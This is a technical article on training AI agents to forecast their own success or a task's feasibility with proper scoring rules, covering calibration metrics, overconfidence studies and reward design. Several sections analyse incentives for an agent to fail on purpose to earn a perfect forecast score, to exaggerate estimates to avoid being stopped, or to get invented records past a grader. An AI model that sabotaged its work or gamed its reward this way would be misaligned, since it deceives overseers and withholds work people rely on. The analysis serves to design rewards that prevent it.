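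A model sometimes gives no probability to score. Turtel and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small open model, on yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, with the negative Brier score as the reward. In training, a missing forecast received a Brier loss of 1.0, the largest possible. In evaluation it received 0.25, the same as a forecast of 0.5, since (1 − 0.5)² and (0 − 0.5)² are both 0.25. That is a mild penalty, only slightly worse than the model's average loss of 0.215 on the 1,265 test questions before training.

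Under the Brier score, a penalty of 0.25 for leaving out the probability would be risky in training. If the agent believes its chance of success is *b*, an honest forecast has an expected loss of *b* × (1 − *b*), which is never above 0.25, so an agent that already forecasts well can't gain by leaving the number out. But an agent that states 0.9 when it should state 0.3 loses 0.57 on average, and could cut that to 0.25 by leaving the number out. Training might teach it to do so before it learns to make a better forecast. A penalty of 1.0 removes this incentive because no forecast can have a larger Brier loss. The log score has no maximum loss, so whatever the penalty for a missing number, some overconfident forecasts will have a larger loss.

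Ye and colleagues define the reward as the forecast score plus a separate format term, which is 0 for a valid answer and negative for a malformed one. They prove that adding this term leaves the best forecasting behaviour unchanged, provided that the agent can produce its best forecasts in a valid format. The term can then only lower the reward of malformed answers, so it can never make a worse forecast earn more than the best one.

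### When training rescales the score

Under a proper scoring rule, an agent maximises its expected score by reporting its honest probability, but a training procedure may not maximise the expected score. GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group, which can undo the rule's effect.

Suppose an agent makes 16 attempts at a task where the right estimate is 0.3. It states 0.2 in eight attempts and 0.4 in the other eight. Both estimates are off by 0.1 and have an expected Brier loss of 0.22. If the label is 1, the rewards are −0.64 for 0.2 and −0.36 for 0.4, so the attempts with 0.2 score 0.14 below the group's average. If the label is 0, the rewards are −0.04 and −0.16, so the attempts with 0.2 score 0.06 above it. Over many such tasks, their average advantage is 0.3 × (−0.14) + 0.7 × 0.06 = 0, as it should be when both estimates have the same expected loss.

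The standard deviation is 0.14 when the label is 1 and 0.06 when it is 0. After dividing by it, stating 0.2 is worth −1 when the label is 1 and +1 when it is 0, for an average of −0.3 + 0.7 = +0.4. Stating 0.4 averages −0.4. Training now pushes the agent's stated probability below 0.3, because the larger errors on the rarer label no longer count for more.

Bereket and Leskovec found this effect in August 2025 with a log-score reward. In a simulation with known probabilities, standard GRPO drove every forecast to the lowest or highest number allowed. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to predict whether switching off a gene would have a strong effect in a cell. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Yes-or-no accuracy was about the same in both cases, so a developer who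 checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

Turtel and colleagues saw the same drift in their 14-billion-parameter model in 2025. With the division, 39.3% of its forecasts were in the bottom or top tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% without it. In October 2026, Ye and colleagues reported that the division made the forecasts of a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, worse under both the Brier and the log score. In their runs the distortion made forecasts too extreme, but their analysis shows that it can flatten them under other conditions. All three papers recommend leaving the division out, though subtracting the group's average does no harm.

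### What properness assumes

The derivations assume that the developer observes the outcome, that the agent can't change it, and that the agent gains nothing from its report except the score.

Feasibility estimates meet the first condition if the developer built the task, because the label saying whether the task can be done exists before the agent starts. The developer can therefore score the estimate even if the agent stops at once. An estimate of whether the agent will succeed can't be scored in that case, because nobody learns how the attempt would have turned out. Boutilier notes in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) that incentives are harder to design when the outcome can be observed only after a particular decision.

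The agent can't change whether anyone could complete the task, but it can easily change whether its own attempt succeeds, for instance by stating a probability of 0 and then failing on purpose to get a perfect score.

Boutilier illustrates the last condition with a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park if the forecast probability of rain is low and otherwise rent a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback. The honest probability still gives the forecaster the best expected score under a proper scoring rule, but the forecaster may gain more overall by exaggerating the chance of rain. An agent has a similar incentive to exaggerate if the developer ends its work whenever its estimate is low, because a higher estimate gives it another chance at the success reward.

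## Calibration, and telling tasks that can be done from tasks that cannot

An agent that has no reason to exaggerate can still forecast badly. Its probabilities may be consistently too high, which is poor calibration. Or it may state much the same probability for tasks that succeed and tasks that fail, which is poor discrimination. A developer with a record of past forecasts can correct probabilities that are too high. But if the agent gives every task the same probability, no correction will show the developer which tasks to stop.

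The Brier score improves with both calibration and discrimination, so a single figure doesn't reveal which of the two an agent lacks.

### Splitting the Brier score

Put all the tasks for which the agent stated the same number into one group. Say that the number was *x* and that a share *o* of the group's tasks turned out to be feasible. The average Brier loss in the group splits like the expected loss of an agent with belief *b*, with *o* in place of *b*, into (*x* − *o*)² + *o* × (1 − *o*). If the group makes up a share *w* of all tasks, and Σ means adding up over the groups, the Brier score for the whole set is

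Σ *w* × (*x* − *o*)² + Σ *w* × *o* × (1 − *o*)

Let *m* be the share of feasible tasks in the whole set, which is Σ *w* × *o*. Multiplying out the square gives

Σ *w* × (*o* − *m*)² = Σ *w* × *o*² − *m*²

The second sum in the Brier score is *m* − Σ *w* × *o*², which therefore equals *m* × (1 − *m*) − Σ *w* × (*o* − *m*)². Putting this back gives

Brier score = Σ *w* × (*x* − *o*)² − Σ *w* × (*o* − *m*)² + *m* × (1 − *m*)

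The first term, reliability, measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies, so lower is better despite the name. The subtracted term, resolution, is large when the agent's groups differ a lot from each other, with nearly all tasks feasible in some and hardly any in others. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on the task set.

In this notation, the expected calibration error (ECE) defined in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) is Σ *w* × |*x* − *o*|. It uses the same gaps as the reliability term but doesn't square them, and it doesn't measure resolution. In practice, researchers group similar forecasts into bins, often ten, which makes the three-part formula only approximate.

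### A task set that is 80% feasible

Suppose a developer tests three agents on 1,000 tasks, of which 800 are feasible. For simplicity, each agent completes every feasible task it continues with, so its chance of success equals the probability that the task is feasible. The stopping threshold is 0.2.

One agent states 0.8 for every task. Its forecasts form a single group, in which *x*, *o* and *m* are all 0.8, so its reliability and resolution are both 0. Its Brier score therefore equals the uncertainty, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Its AUROC is 0.5, because every comparison between a feasible and an infeasible task is a tie, which counts as half. The agent continues with all 200 infeasible tasks. Raising the threshold above 0.8 would make it stop on every task, including the 800 feasible ones.

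The other two agents look for warning signs and find them on 200 tasks, of which 180 are infeasible. Of the remaining 800 tasks, 780 are feasible. The calibrated agent states 0.10 when it sees the signs and 0.975 when it doesn't, which matches the share of feasible tasks in each group. The overconfident agent sees the same signs but states 0.60 and 0.95.

| | Constant agent | Calibrated agent | Overconfident agent |
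|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0 | 0 | 0.051 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.123 | 0.123 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.038 | 0.088 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Infeasible tasks stopped | 0 of 200 | 180 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

A developer who looked only at ECE would rate the constant agent as highly as the calibrated one, and above the overconfident one. Like the constant agent, the overconfident agent never stops, but the developer can fix this using its past forecasts. Only 10% of the tasks it forecast at 0.60 were feasible, so the developer can treat a forecast of 0.60 as 0.10. The agent would then stop on the same 200 tasks as the calibrated agent, of which 180 are infeasible and 20 are feasible. Corrections that keep the forecasts in the same order don't change AUROC, so it shows how well the forecasts could separate feasible from infeasible tasks once corrected.

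The example also shows that a forecaster who knows only the overall success rate *m* gets a Brier score of *m* × (1 − *m*), which serves as a minimum standard.

### Forecasts before, during and after a coding task

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, published forecasts in February 2026 for 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of hard software problems whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of them, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% and Gemini 3 Pro solved 22%. For each model, a separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success, using one of four prompts:

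- Before the work, the forecaster read the task and could search the code, but not run or change it.
- At 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through, it read the record so far and considered whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion.
- After the work, it reviewed the finished change and estimated the probability that it was correct.
- In a second version of the final review, the prompt told it that its job was to find problems, and only then asked for the estimate.

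| Model and success rate | Forecast | Average estimate | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before | 70% | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| | After | 73% | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 61% | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| | After | 77% | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 62% | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before | 64% | 0.64 | 0.34 |
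| | After | 61% | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 47% | 0.64 | 0.26 |

In the paper's best-known result, Gemini 3 Pro estimated a 77% chance of success on average but succeeded on 22% of tasks. Its estimates before the work were even higher, at 99%. Stating 0.5 for every task would have scored 0.25, which is better than all nine Brier scores in the table. Always stating the model's own success rate would have scored 0.23 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.17 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.20 for Claude Opus 4.5.

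Gemini's forecasts before the work are close to those of the constant agent. If it had stated 0.99 for every task, the reliability would be (0.99 − 0.22)² = 0.59 and the uncertainty 0.17, for a Brier score of 0.76. The measured score was 0.77, so the forecasts had hardly any resolution. Training could cut the score to 0.17 just by teaching the model to state 0.22 every time, but the model still couldn't pick out which tasks to stop. A large improvement in the Brier score after training is therefore weak evidence that the model can tell which tasks can be done, unless the AUROC rises too.

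All these numbers are success estimates. Since every SWE-bench Pro task has a known solution, 0.99 would have been an excellent feasibility estimate. The experiment shows that the models misjudged their own chances, but it can't show whether they would recognise an infeasible task.

For all three models, forecasts made before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than those made in the ordinary review afterwards, even though the reviewer had seen the finished change. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. In one task, which involved a dark-mode setting in a web browser, the forecaster gave 45% beforehand because the agent might not know the exact name of an option. The reviewer found the logic sound and gave 82%, but the change failed. The evidence for the general pattern is thin. That all three models went the same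 way is some support, but none of the differences was statistically significant. GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC, for example, had a 95% confidence interval of 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs made every model less overconfident, at roughly twice the cost per task ($0.52 against $0.23). GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates almost equally for changes that passed (by 0.11) and changes that failed (by 0.12). Fitting a correction curve to the ordinary reviews gave much better calibration, with an ECE of 0.01 compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting prompt. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.5 fell by 0.08 on changes that passed and 0.16 on those that failed, and estimates from Gemini 3 Pro fell by 0.05 and 0.18. These differences would mean that the prompt helped both models tell passing changes from failing ones, but with 100 tasks they could be due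 to chance (*p* = 0.09 and 0.18).

Kaddour and colleagues also found that one way of combining forecasts improved discrimination but worsened calibration. For GPT-5.2-Codex, taking the higher of the estimates from before and after the work gave the best AUROC, 0.68, and the worst ECE, 0.44.

Forecasts made during the work matter most for deciding whether to stop. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters. Its ECE improved from 0.31 to 0.21 over the same period, while its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52. Its estimates fell for successful and failed attempts alike, and since most attempts fail, this brought the average closer to the actual success rate. The drop was slightly larger on attempts that succeeded (46 percentage points) than on those that failed (38 points), so a rule that stopped the agent when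 confidence dropped sharply would have done a little worse than stopping at random.

Gemini 3 Pro is a counterexample. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 as the work went on, but this result is based on only 22 successes.

### Forecasts after every tool call

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, had the agent doing the task forecast its own success. They began in December 2025 with a simpler case, 1,140 short Python problems from BigCodeBench. They asked each model to estimate, as a percentage, its chance of solving the problem in one try, without solving it first, and warned that failing later would be a very costly mistake. The model then tried the problem in a separate session. They switched off the hidden reasoning of reasoning models, which could otherwise have solved the problem before giving an estimate.

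All the Llama, GPT and Claude models overestimated their success rates, despite the warning. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, so they tended to give higher probabilities to problems they could solve than to problems they couldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this. The Claude models improved on both measures with each successive model, but most of them still had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models.

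For longer work, Barkan and colleagues used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports. Each agent had 70 tool calls, and after every call it gave a success estimate, *p*, the likelihood that it would fix the bug with the calls it had left. The researchers told each agent in the prompt that a task might be impossible and that accurate estimates mattered more than fixing the bug. They expected the estimates to improve as the agents learned more about each task.

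For most of the ten models and settings, forecasts did not improve as the model worked. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Discrimination was significantly better after submission than after the first tool call for four OpenAI models or settings: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off. The reasoning models forecast no better than the others, and some did worse.

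The Sonnet models' AUROC first rose and then fell below where it had started. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would go on to solve, which at first separated these from the rest. It rose more slowly on tasks they would fail, but by the later steps it was again similar for both kinds of task. A developer who can ask such an agent only once whether to continue should probably ask early. But when an agent submitted early, Barkan and colleagues carried its last forecast forward to all later steps, so the figures for late steps mix finished work with work in progress, and only work in progress could still be stopped.

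Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, found a different pattern in agents that search the web to answer difficult questions. They tested five open models, from Qwen3.5-27B to Kimi K2.6, in August 2026, with eight attempts at each question and a stated confidence at every step. Halfway through an attempt, the average AUROC was at most 0.60. It was still below 0.70 when the attempt was 90% complete, then rose to 0.85 at the final step. The pattern was the same for three ways of asking for the confidence, and for attempts to combine it with the model's word-by-word probabilities.

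An AUROC of 0.60 is little help in deciding which attempts to stop. If the developer ended every attempt whose stated confidence was below 80% at the halfway point, this would stop 62% of the attempts that were going to fail. But 32% of the ended attempts would have succeeded, compared with 38% if the developer had ended attempts at random.

Coding outcomes were easier to forecast. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the halfway AUROC was 0.72 for GLM-4.7, 0.78 for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and 0.66 for Qwen3.5-27B. Li and colleagues think this is because a search agent can freely drop one line of inquiry and start another, whereas a coding agent has to work with the files it has already changed. They found phrases such as "let me try a different approach" in 87% of attempts on BrowseComp, one of their sets of search questions, with an average of 8.5 changes of direction per attempt,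 and far fewer in the coding tasks.

At the end of the coding attempts, the AUROC was 0.79 to 0.87, much higher than the 0.51 to 0.58 for Kaddour and colleagues' ordinary reviews. The models and tasks differ, but the evidence available to the forecaster may matter more. An agent at the end of its own attempt has run commands and seen the errors, while Kaddour and colleagues' reviewer could only read the code.

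### Easy tasks, long attempts and a flattering AUROC

An AUROC pooled over many tasks can be high even if the agent's forecasts don't reflect how its current attempt is going. Suppose half the tasks are easy for the agent, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 10% success rate. At every step, it states 0.9 for an easy task and 0.1 for a hard one. Of its successes, 90% are on easy tasks, and of its failures, 90% are on hard ones. A random success then has a higher forecast than a random failure with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the two tie with probability 0.18. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. Among attempts at the same task it is only 0.5, so the agent could use its forecasts to choose which tasks to start, but not to choose which attempts at a given task to abandon.

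Researchers can separate the two abilities by comparing attempts at the same task, as *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) does for some of its results. This comparison only works on tasks with both successful and failed attempts, and the paper had so few of these that the margins of error were wide.

The length of an attempt can inflate the AUROC too. In June 2026, Matsnev tested GPT-5.1 on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and multiplied together the confidences it stated at each step. The product predicted success with an AUROC of between 0.90 and 0.96 across three ways of prompting. When Matsnev replaced every stated confidence with a random number, the AUROC was still between 0.92 and 0.94. Long attempts usually fail in ALFWorld, and multiplying more confidences, real or random, makes the product smaller. On shopping tasks, the AUROC with random numbers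 was within 0.07 of the AUROC with the stated confidences. A developer should therefore check whether the agent's forecasts predict success better than a count of the steps, which takes no extra work to obtain.

### Small models and recent ones

In *Blind Spots* (October 2026), Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary compared a large open model, GLM-5.2, with two small ones, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B. Each model read command-line tasks and, without access to the computer, stated the probability that it would complete each one. The researchers averaged five estimates per task and compared the average with the results of up to 32 real attempts, which give a good measure of the success rate *r*.

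| | GLM-5.2 | Tmax-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, TBLite (100 tasks) | 73% | 55% | 42% |
| Overestimate, in percentage points | 13 | 22 | 38 |
| Success rate, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | 62% | 32% | 22% |
| Overestimate, in percentage points | 15 | 24 | 41 |

On the harder set, all three models lowered their forecasts, but by less than their success rates fell. On TBLite, GLM-5.2's Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.30 for Tmax-9B and 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B. Suvarna and colleagues take this as a sign that the large model is better calibrated, and the overestimates support this interpretation. But the uncertainty term is 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.20 for GLM-5.2 and 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.25 for Tmax-9B, so about half the difference between their Brier scores comes from GLM-5.2 succeeding more often. Even GLM-5.2 scored slightly worse than a constant forecast of its own success rate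 would have.

The paper doesn't report an AUROC, but one of its examples suggests what it might be for the small models. On a task about authentication for a web connection, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both stated a probability of 88%. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts (81%), and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Qwen3.5-9B may have correctly judged that the task was doable but not considered whether it could do the task itself.

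For some of the newest models, the closest measurements are of their predictions of how long they will take. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, October 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 mostly overestimated their own running times, so these models' forecasts about themselves are not always optimistic.

An earlier round of the same work found behavior much like the constant agent's. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both predicted roughly an hour and a half for most programming tasks, and neither model's forecasts varied much with the length of the task. Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average, so it looked well calibrated, while GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes and looked four times too pessimistic. Opus 4.8's apparent calibration was luck and would disappear if the mix of tasks changed.

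### Why confidence can rise while the work goes badly

One explanation is that agents become committed to what they have already done. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) formalizes this for models that reason about a question. The model starts with a guess, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that guess and so tends to support it. The model's confidence grows with the amount of support, but the initial guess has already determined whether the answer is right. The paper only sketches a proof, and it assumes that nothing the model learns later can change the answer. That assumption may not hold for agents, which get test results and error messages from outside. Li and colleagues' search agents changed direction constantly.

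Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers were overconfident about work done by another agent, so an agent doesn't need a stake in the work to overrate it. They also had models review each other's changes in a small test with 25 tasks. On average, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own model's changes 74% and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini 3 Pro gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. A preference for one's own work therefore can't explain overconfidence in general. Matsnev compared ways of prompting GPT-5.1, including one that let it see the confidence it had stated at earlier steps and one that didn't. It was overconfident on all five sets of tasks in both cases, so a model can be overconfident without sticking to its earlier estimates.

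The remaining contrast is that Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell when it read another agent's record, while the Claude Sonnet models' estimates rose as they did the work themselves. That fits the commitment explanation, but the models, tasks and prompts all differed, and Kaddour and colleagues' prompt specifically asked about signs of confusion. A proper test, which none of these experiments ran, would stop an agent partway, give its record to a fresh copy of the same model, and ask both for a forecast with the same prompt.

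A second explanation is that the growing record of the work makes the model worse at using early warning signs. This is largely untested. A direct test would add irrelevant material to the record and check whether the forecast changed. Existing results do show that a longer record doesn't consistently raise or lower confidence. GPT-4o's overconfidence shrank as its record grew. In Li and colleagues' search tasks, where about 31% of attempts succeeded, average confidence fell from 77% at the halfway point to 65% at the end.

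The model may also contain information about its chance of success that its stated probability leaves out. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) reports that signals read from inside the model predicted success better than the probabilities of the words it produced, in all nine combinations of model and test environment. Because the comparison used word probabilities rather than stated confidence, it is only weak evidence that agents could report more than they do.

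The third common explanation is training on success alone. Rewarding success gives the agent no reason to state an accurate probability, but it also gives no direct reason to state one that is too high. Such training could raise the stated probability only indirectly, for instance by making the agent more persistent. To test this, a developer would have to measure the same model's forecasts before and after the training.

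Suvarna and colleagues' small models come closest to such a comparison, because Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training for command-line work, though comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the success reward. With the further training, the success rate on TBLite rose from 42% to 55%, while the average forecast fell from about 80% to 77%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, success rose from 22% to 32% and the forecast fell from about 63% to 56%. Overconfidence fell on both sets, mostly because the model had become better at the tasks.

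## Adding the forecast score to the reward for success

Developers want an agent to finish tasks and also to state accurate probabilities, so the obvious step is to add the two rewards together. Let *L* be the reward for success and *w* the weight on the Brier score. An agent that states the number *x* then earns

*L* × success − *w* × (*x* − outcome)²

Success is 1 or 0, as before. The outcome is what the agent forecasts, either its own success or whether the task can be done. The incentives differ because the agent can change only its own success.

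### Forecasting its own success

Suppose the forecast is about the current attempt, so the outcome is the same 0 or 1 as the success. The stated number affects only the Brier term, so the agent still does best by stating its true chance of success, *p*. Its expected penalty is then *w* × *p* × (1 − *p*), and an honest attempt is worth

*L* × *p* − *w* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

With *L* = *w* = 1, this is *p* − *p* + *p*², or simply *p*².

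The agent has another option, which is to fail on purpose. It can submit an empty file and state a probability of 0. It earns nothing for success and loses nothing on the forecast, so the total is 0. To compare the two options, take out a factor of *p* from the value of the honest attempt:

*p* × (*L* − *w* + *w* × *p*)

This is above 0 when *p* is greater than 1 − *L*/*w*. If *L* is at least as large as *w*, that threshold is 0 or negative, so the agent never gains by failing on purpose. If *L* is smaller than *w*, the agent gains by failing on purpose whenever *p* is between 0 and 1 − *L*/*w*. With *L* = 1 and *w* = 2, for example, the threshold is 0.5. At a chance of 0.4, an honest attempt is worth 0.4 − 2 × 0.24 = −0.08.

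Economists knew of this problem before anyone trained language models this way. *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013), a paper on auctions, mentions earlier research on forecasters who take undesirable actions to make their predictions more accurate, and on "principal-aligned" scoring rules that reward beneficial actions instead.

The log score has the problem at any weight. An honest attempt is worth

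*L* × *p* + *w* × [*p* × ln *p* + (1 − *p*) × ln(1 − *p*)]

and failing on purpose with a forecast of 0 is again worth 0, since ln 1 = 0. At equal weights of 1, an honest attempt is worth −0.19 at *p* = 0.5, −0.07 at *p* = 0.6 and +0.09 at *p* = 0.7. The break-even point is about 0.65, as Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, also calculate. An agent with a 60% chance of completing a task would earn more by sabotaging it.

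A larger success reward shrinks this range but can't eliminate it. The term with ln(1 − *p*) is negative, so an honest attempt is worth less than *p* × (*L* + *w* × ln *p*). That is below 0 whenever *p* is below *e* to the power −*L*/*w*, where *e* (about 2.718) is the base of the natural logarithm. Even if *L* is five times *w*, deliberate failure is worth more than an honest attempt for every *p* below 0.0067 and for some values above it.

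### The condition for a safe sum

Damani and colleagues prove two properties of the sum with *L* = *w* = 1 (their Theorem 1). For any answer, the model's expected reward is highest when it states that answer's true probability of being correct. Among answers with honestly stated probabilities, the expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be correct.

Their appendix extends this to other proper scoring rules. Write *S*(*x*, 1) for the loss when the agent states *x* and succeeds, and *S*(*x*, 0) for the loss when it states *x* and fails. The theorem holds if and only if

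*S*(*x*, 1) − *S*(*x*, 0) ≤ *L* for every *x* from 0 to 1

The straight lines used earlier to derive the proper rules also explain this condition. If the agent always states the same *x*, its expected reward is a straight line in *p*, starting at −*S*(*x*, 0) and rising by *L* − *S*(*x*, 1) + *S*(*x*, 0) as *p* goes from 0 to 1. An honest agent is always on the highest line. If no line slopes downwards, the agent can never gain by lowering its chance of success, but if one does, there is a range of *p* where the agent gains by getting worse at the task. The condition therefore requires that success earn at least as much reward as failure, whatever number the agent has stated.

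For the Brier score, the difference in losses is *w* × [(1 − *x*)² − *x*²], which simplifies to *w* × (1 − 2*x*). It is largest at *x* = 0, where it equals *w*, so *L* must be at least *w*. For the log score, the difference is *w* × ln((1 − *x*)/*x*), which grows without limit as *x* approaches 0. Damani and colleagues therefore restrict the theorem to bounded scores, though *L* must still be large enough for the bound. Restricting the agent to forecasts between 1% and 99% bounds the log score, but *L* must then be at least *w* × ln 99, or about 4.6*w*.

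At equal weights, the Brier score only just meets the condition. With a stated probability of 0, a correct answer earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong answer. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) worried that this overlap could make training unstable for agents that use tools, so they also tried *w* = 1/3, which guarantees a correct answer at least 2/3. They designed another reward with separate weights on the forecast for correct and wrong answers. This is the same sum with a larger *L* if the two weights are equal, but the rule is no longer proper if they differ.

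*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a more general rule, for forecasts about the results of any action. The forecast score must be smaller than the smallest difference in value between two actions, so it can never change which action is best. For an agent choosing between approaches with a 30% and a 31% chance of success, the forecast score would have to be less than 0.01. The Brier score can have a much larger weight when the forecast is about success itself, because the approach with the better chance of success then also has the higher total.

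Tan and colleagues extend the theorem in another way, to rewards for success that depend on the stated probability, *x*. One of their rules gives a reward of *x* for a success and *x* + ln(1 − *x*) for a failure. This rule is strictly proper, its penalty for failure grows without limit as *x* approaches 1, and it gives the agent no reason to fail on purpose. But at low probabilities it behaves like half a Brier score, so it lacks the sensitivity near 0 that the log score has and that a developer with a low stopping threshold would want.

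### What the sum does to the decision to stop

When the success reward and the forecast score have equal weight, an attempt with an honest forecast has an expected reward of *p*². Stopping gets 0, whether the developer counts it as a failure with a forecast of 0 or doesn't score it at all. Since *p*² is never negative, the sum alone gives the agent no more reason to stop than the success reward did.

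Adding the forecast score makes hopeless attempts less attractive. Suppose the agent looking for eleven records knows that six of them never existed and has a 2% chance of getting invented ones past the grading program. If the same program also determines the outcome used to score the forecast, the agent does best by stating 0.02. It then earns 0.02² = 0.0004 on average, instead of the 0.02 it would earn without the forecast score. This is one fiftieth as much, but still more than it would earn by stopping honestly.

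Now suppose each attempt costs the agent 0.04, whatever its result. Under the success reward alone, the agent stops below *p* = 0.04. Under the sum at equal weights, it continues if *p*² − 0.04 is positive, so its threshold is 0.2. Other weights give other thresholds:

| Weight on the Brier score, with *L* = 1 | Stopping threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 |
| 1/3 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.54 |

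The threshold rises because an agent that continues with an uncertain task risks a forecast penalty, which it can avoid by stopping, since that makes the outcome certain. With a 15% chance of success, the agent would gain 0.15 − 0.04 = 0.11 by continuing under the success reward alone. With the forecast score added, it would lose 0.04 − 0.0225 = 0.0175 by continuing, so it stops.

If an attempt really costs the developer 0.04, the agent now requires five times the chance of success that would justify that cost. The developer could restore the threshold of 0.04 by charging only 0.04², or 0.0016. The correct charge depends on the real cost, so an attempt that really costs 0.1 would need a charge of 0.01.

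A penalty for failure moves the threshold for stopping much further. *CalibraRL* (2026) gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, then subtracts a Brier penalty. Success earns 2 more than failure before the Brier penalty, so the agent has no reason to fail on purpose if the Brier weight is at most 2. But if an honest stop earned 0, the agent would stop when its chance of success was below 50% with no Brier penalty, or below 62% with a Brier weight of 1. *CalibraRL* instead bases the reward for declining on how reliable the model's other answers to the same question are.

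### Forecasting whether the task can be done

Suppose instead that the developer scores the forecast against the task's fixed feasibility label. Let *f* be the agent's probability that the task is feasible and *s* its chance of completing it if so. An attempt is worth

*L* × *f* × *s* − *w* × *f* × (1 − *f*)

and stopping, or failing on purpose, is worth

−*w* × *f* × (1 − *f*)

The forecast penalty is the same in both cases, so an agent that fails on purpose gives up its chance of the success reward and gains nothing. This is true at any weight and under any proper scoring rule, so the developer can use the log score here without worrying about sabotage.

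If the agent always completes feasible tasks, *s* is 1. With *L* = 1 and a cost of 0.04, it continues whenever *f* is above 0.04, the same threshold as under the success reward alone. But the developer has to score the forecast on every task, including those where the agent stops. If stopping left the forecast unscored, the agent could again stop to avoid the penalty, and the threshold would return to 0.2.

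However, a feasibility score leaves the gain from inventing records at the full 0.02, while scoring the agent's own success reduces it to 0.0004.

Because the Brier score rewards gathering evidence, it can also prolong the agent's work. Suppose success is worth 1, an attempt subtracts 0.04, and the agent gives the task a 50% chance of being feasible. A lookup would settle whether it is. Without a forecast score, starting at once is worth 0.5 − 0.04 = 0.46. Doing the lookup first is worth 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.48, because the agent then makes an attempt only if the task is feasible, so the lookup adds 0.02. If the developer adds a Brier score with a weight of 1 and takes the forecast after the lookup, the lookup also removes an expected penalty of 0.25. The agent would then accept a deduction of up to 0.27 for the lookup, more than six times the deduction for an attempt.

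If the developer takes the forecast at the end, the attempt itself can serve as a lookup. An agent that completes every feasible task knows after trying whether the task was feasible, so it can make a perfect forecast. Compared with stopping, continuing raises its expected success reward by *f* and lowers its expected forecast penalty by *f* × (1 − *f*). It breaks even when 2*f* − *f*² = 0.04, which gives a threshold of 1 − √0.96, or about 0.02. Such an agent would work on tasks that it believed were 97% likely to be impossible, partly to improve its forecast.

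For an agent that always completes feasible tasks, with equal weights and a cost of 0.04 per attempt, the thresholds are:

| Reward | Gain from continuing, before the cost | Stopping threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | *p* | 0.04 |
| Plus a forecast of its own success | *p*² | 0.20 |
| Plus a feasibility forecast before the attempt | *p* | 0.04 |
| Plus a feasibility forecast after the attempt | 2*p* − *p*² | 0.02 |

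### Training a model on the sum

Damani and colleagues tested the sum of the forecast score and the reward for success in 2025, weighting the two equally and scoring the model's forecast of its own success. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where answering requires combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. The researchers had removed both needed paragraphs from a third of the questions, one from another third and neither from the rest. The model reasoned about the question, answered it, analyzed what might be wrong with the answer and stated a probability that it was correct. The researchers trained another copy of the model on correctness alone.

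| Test questions | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, needed paragraphs present | Success only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| | Sum | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
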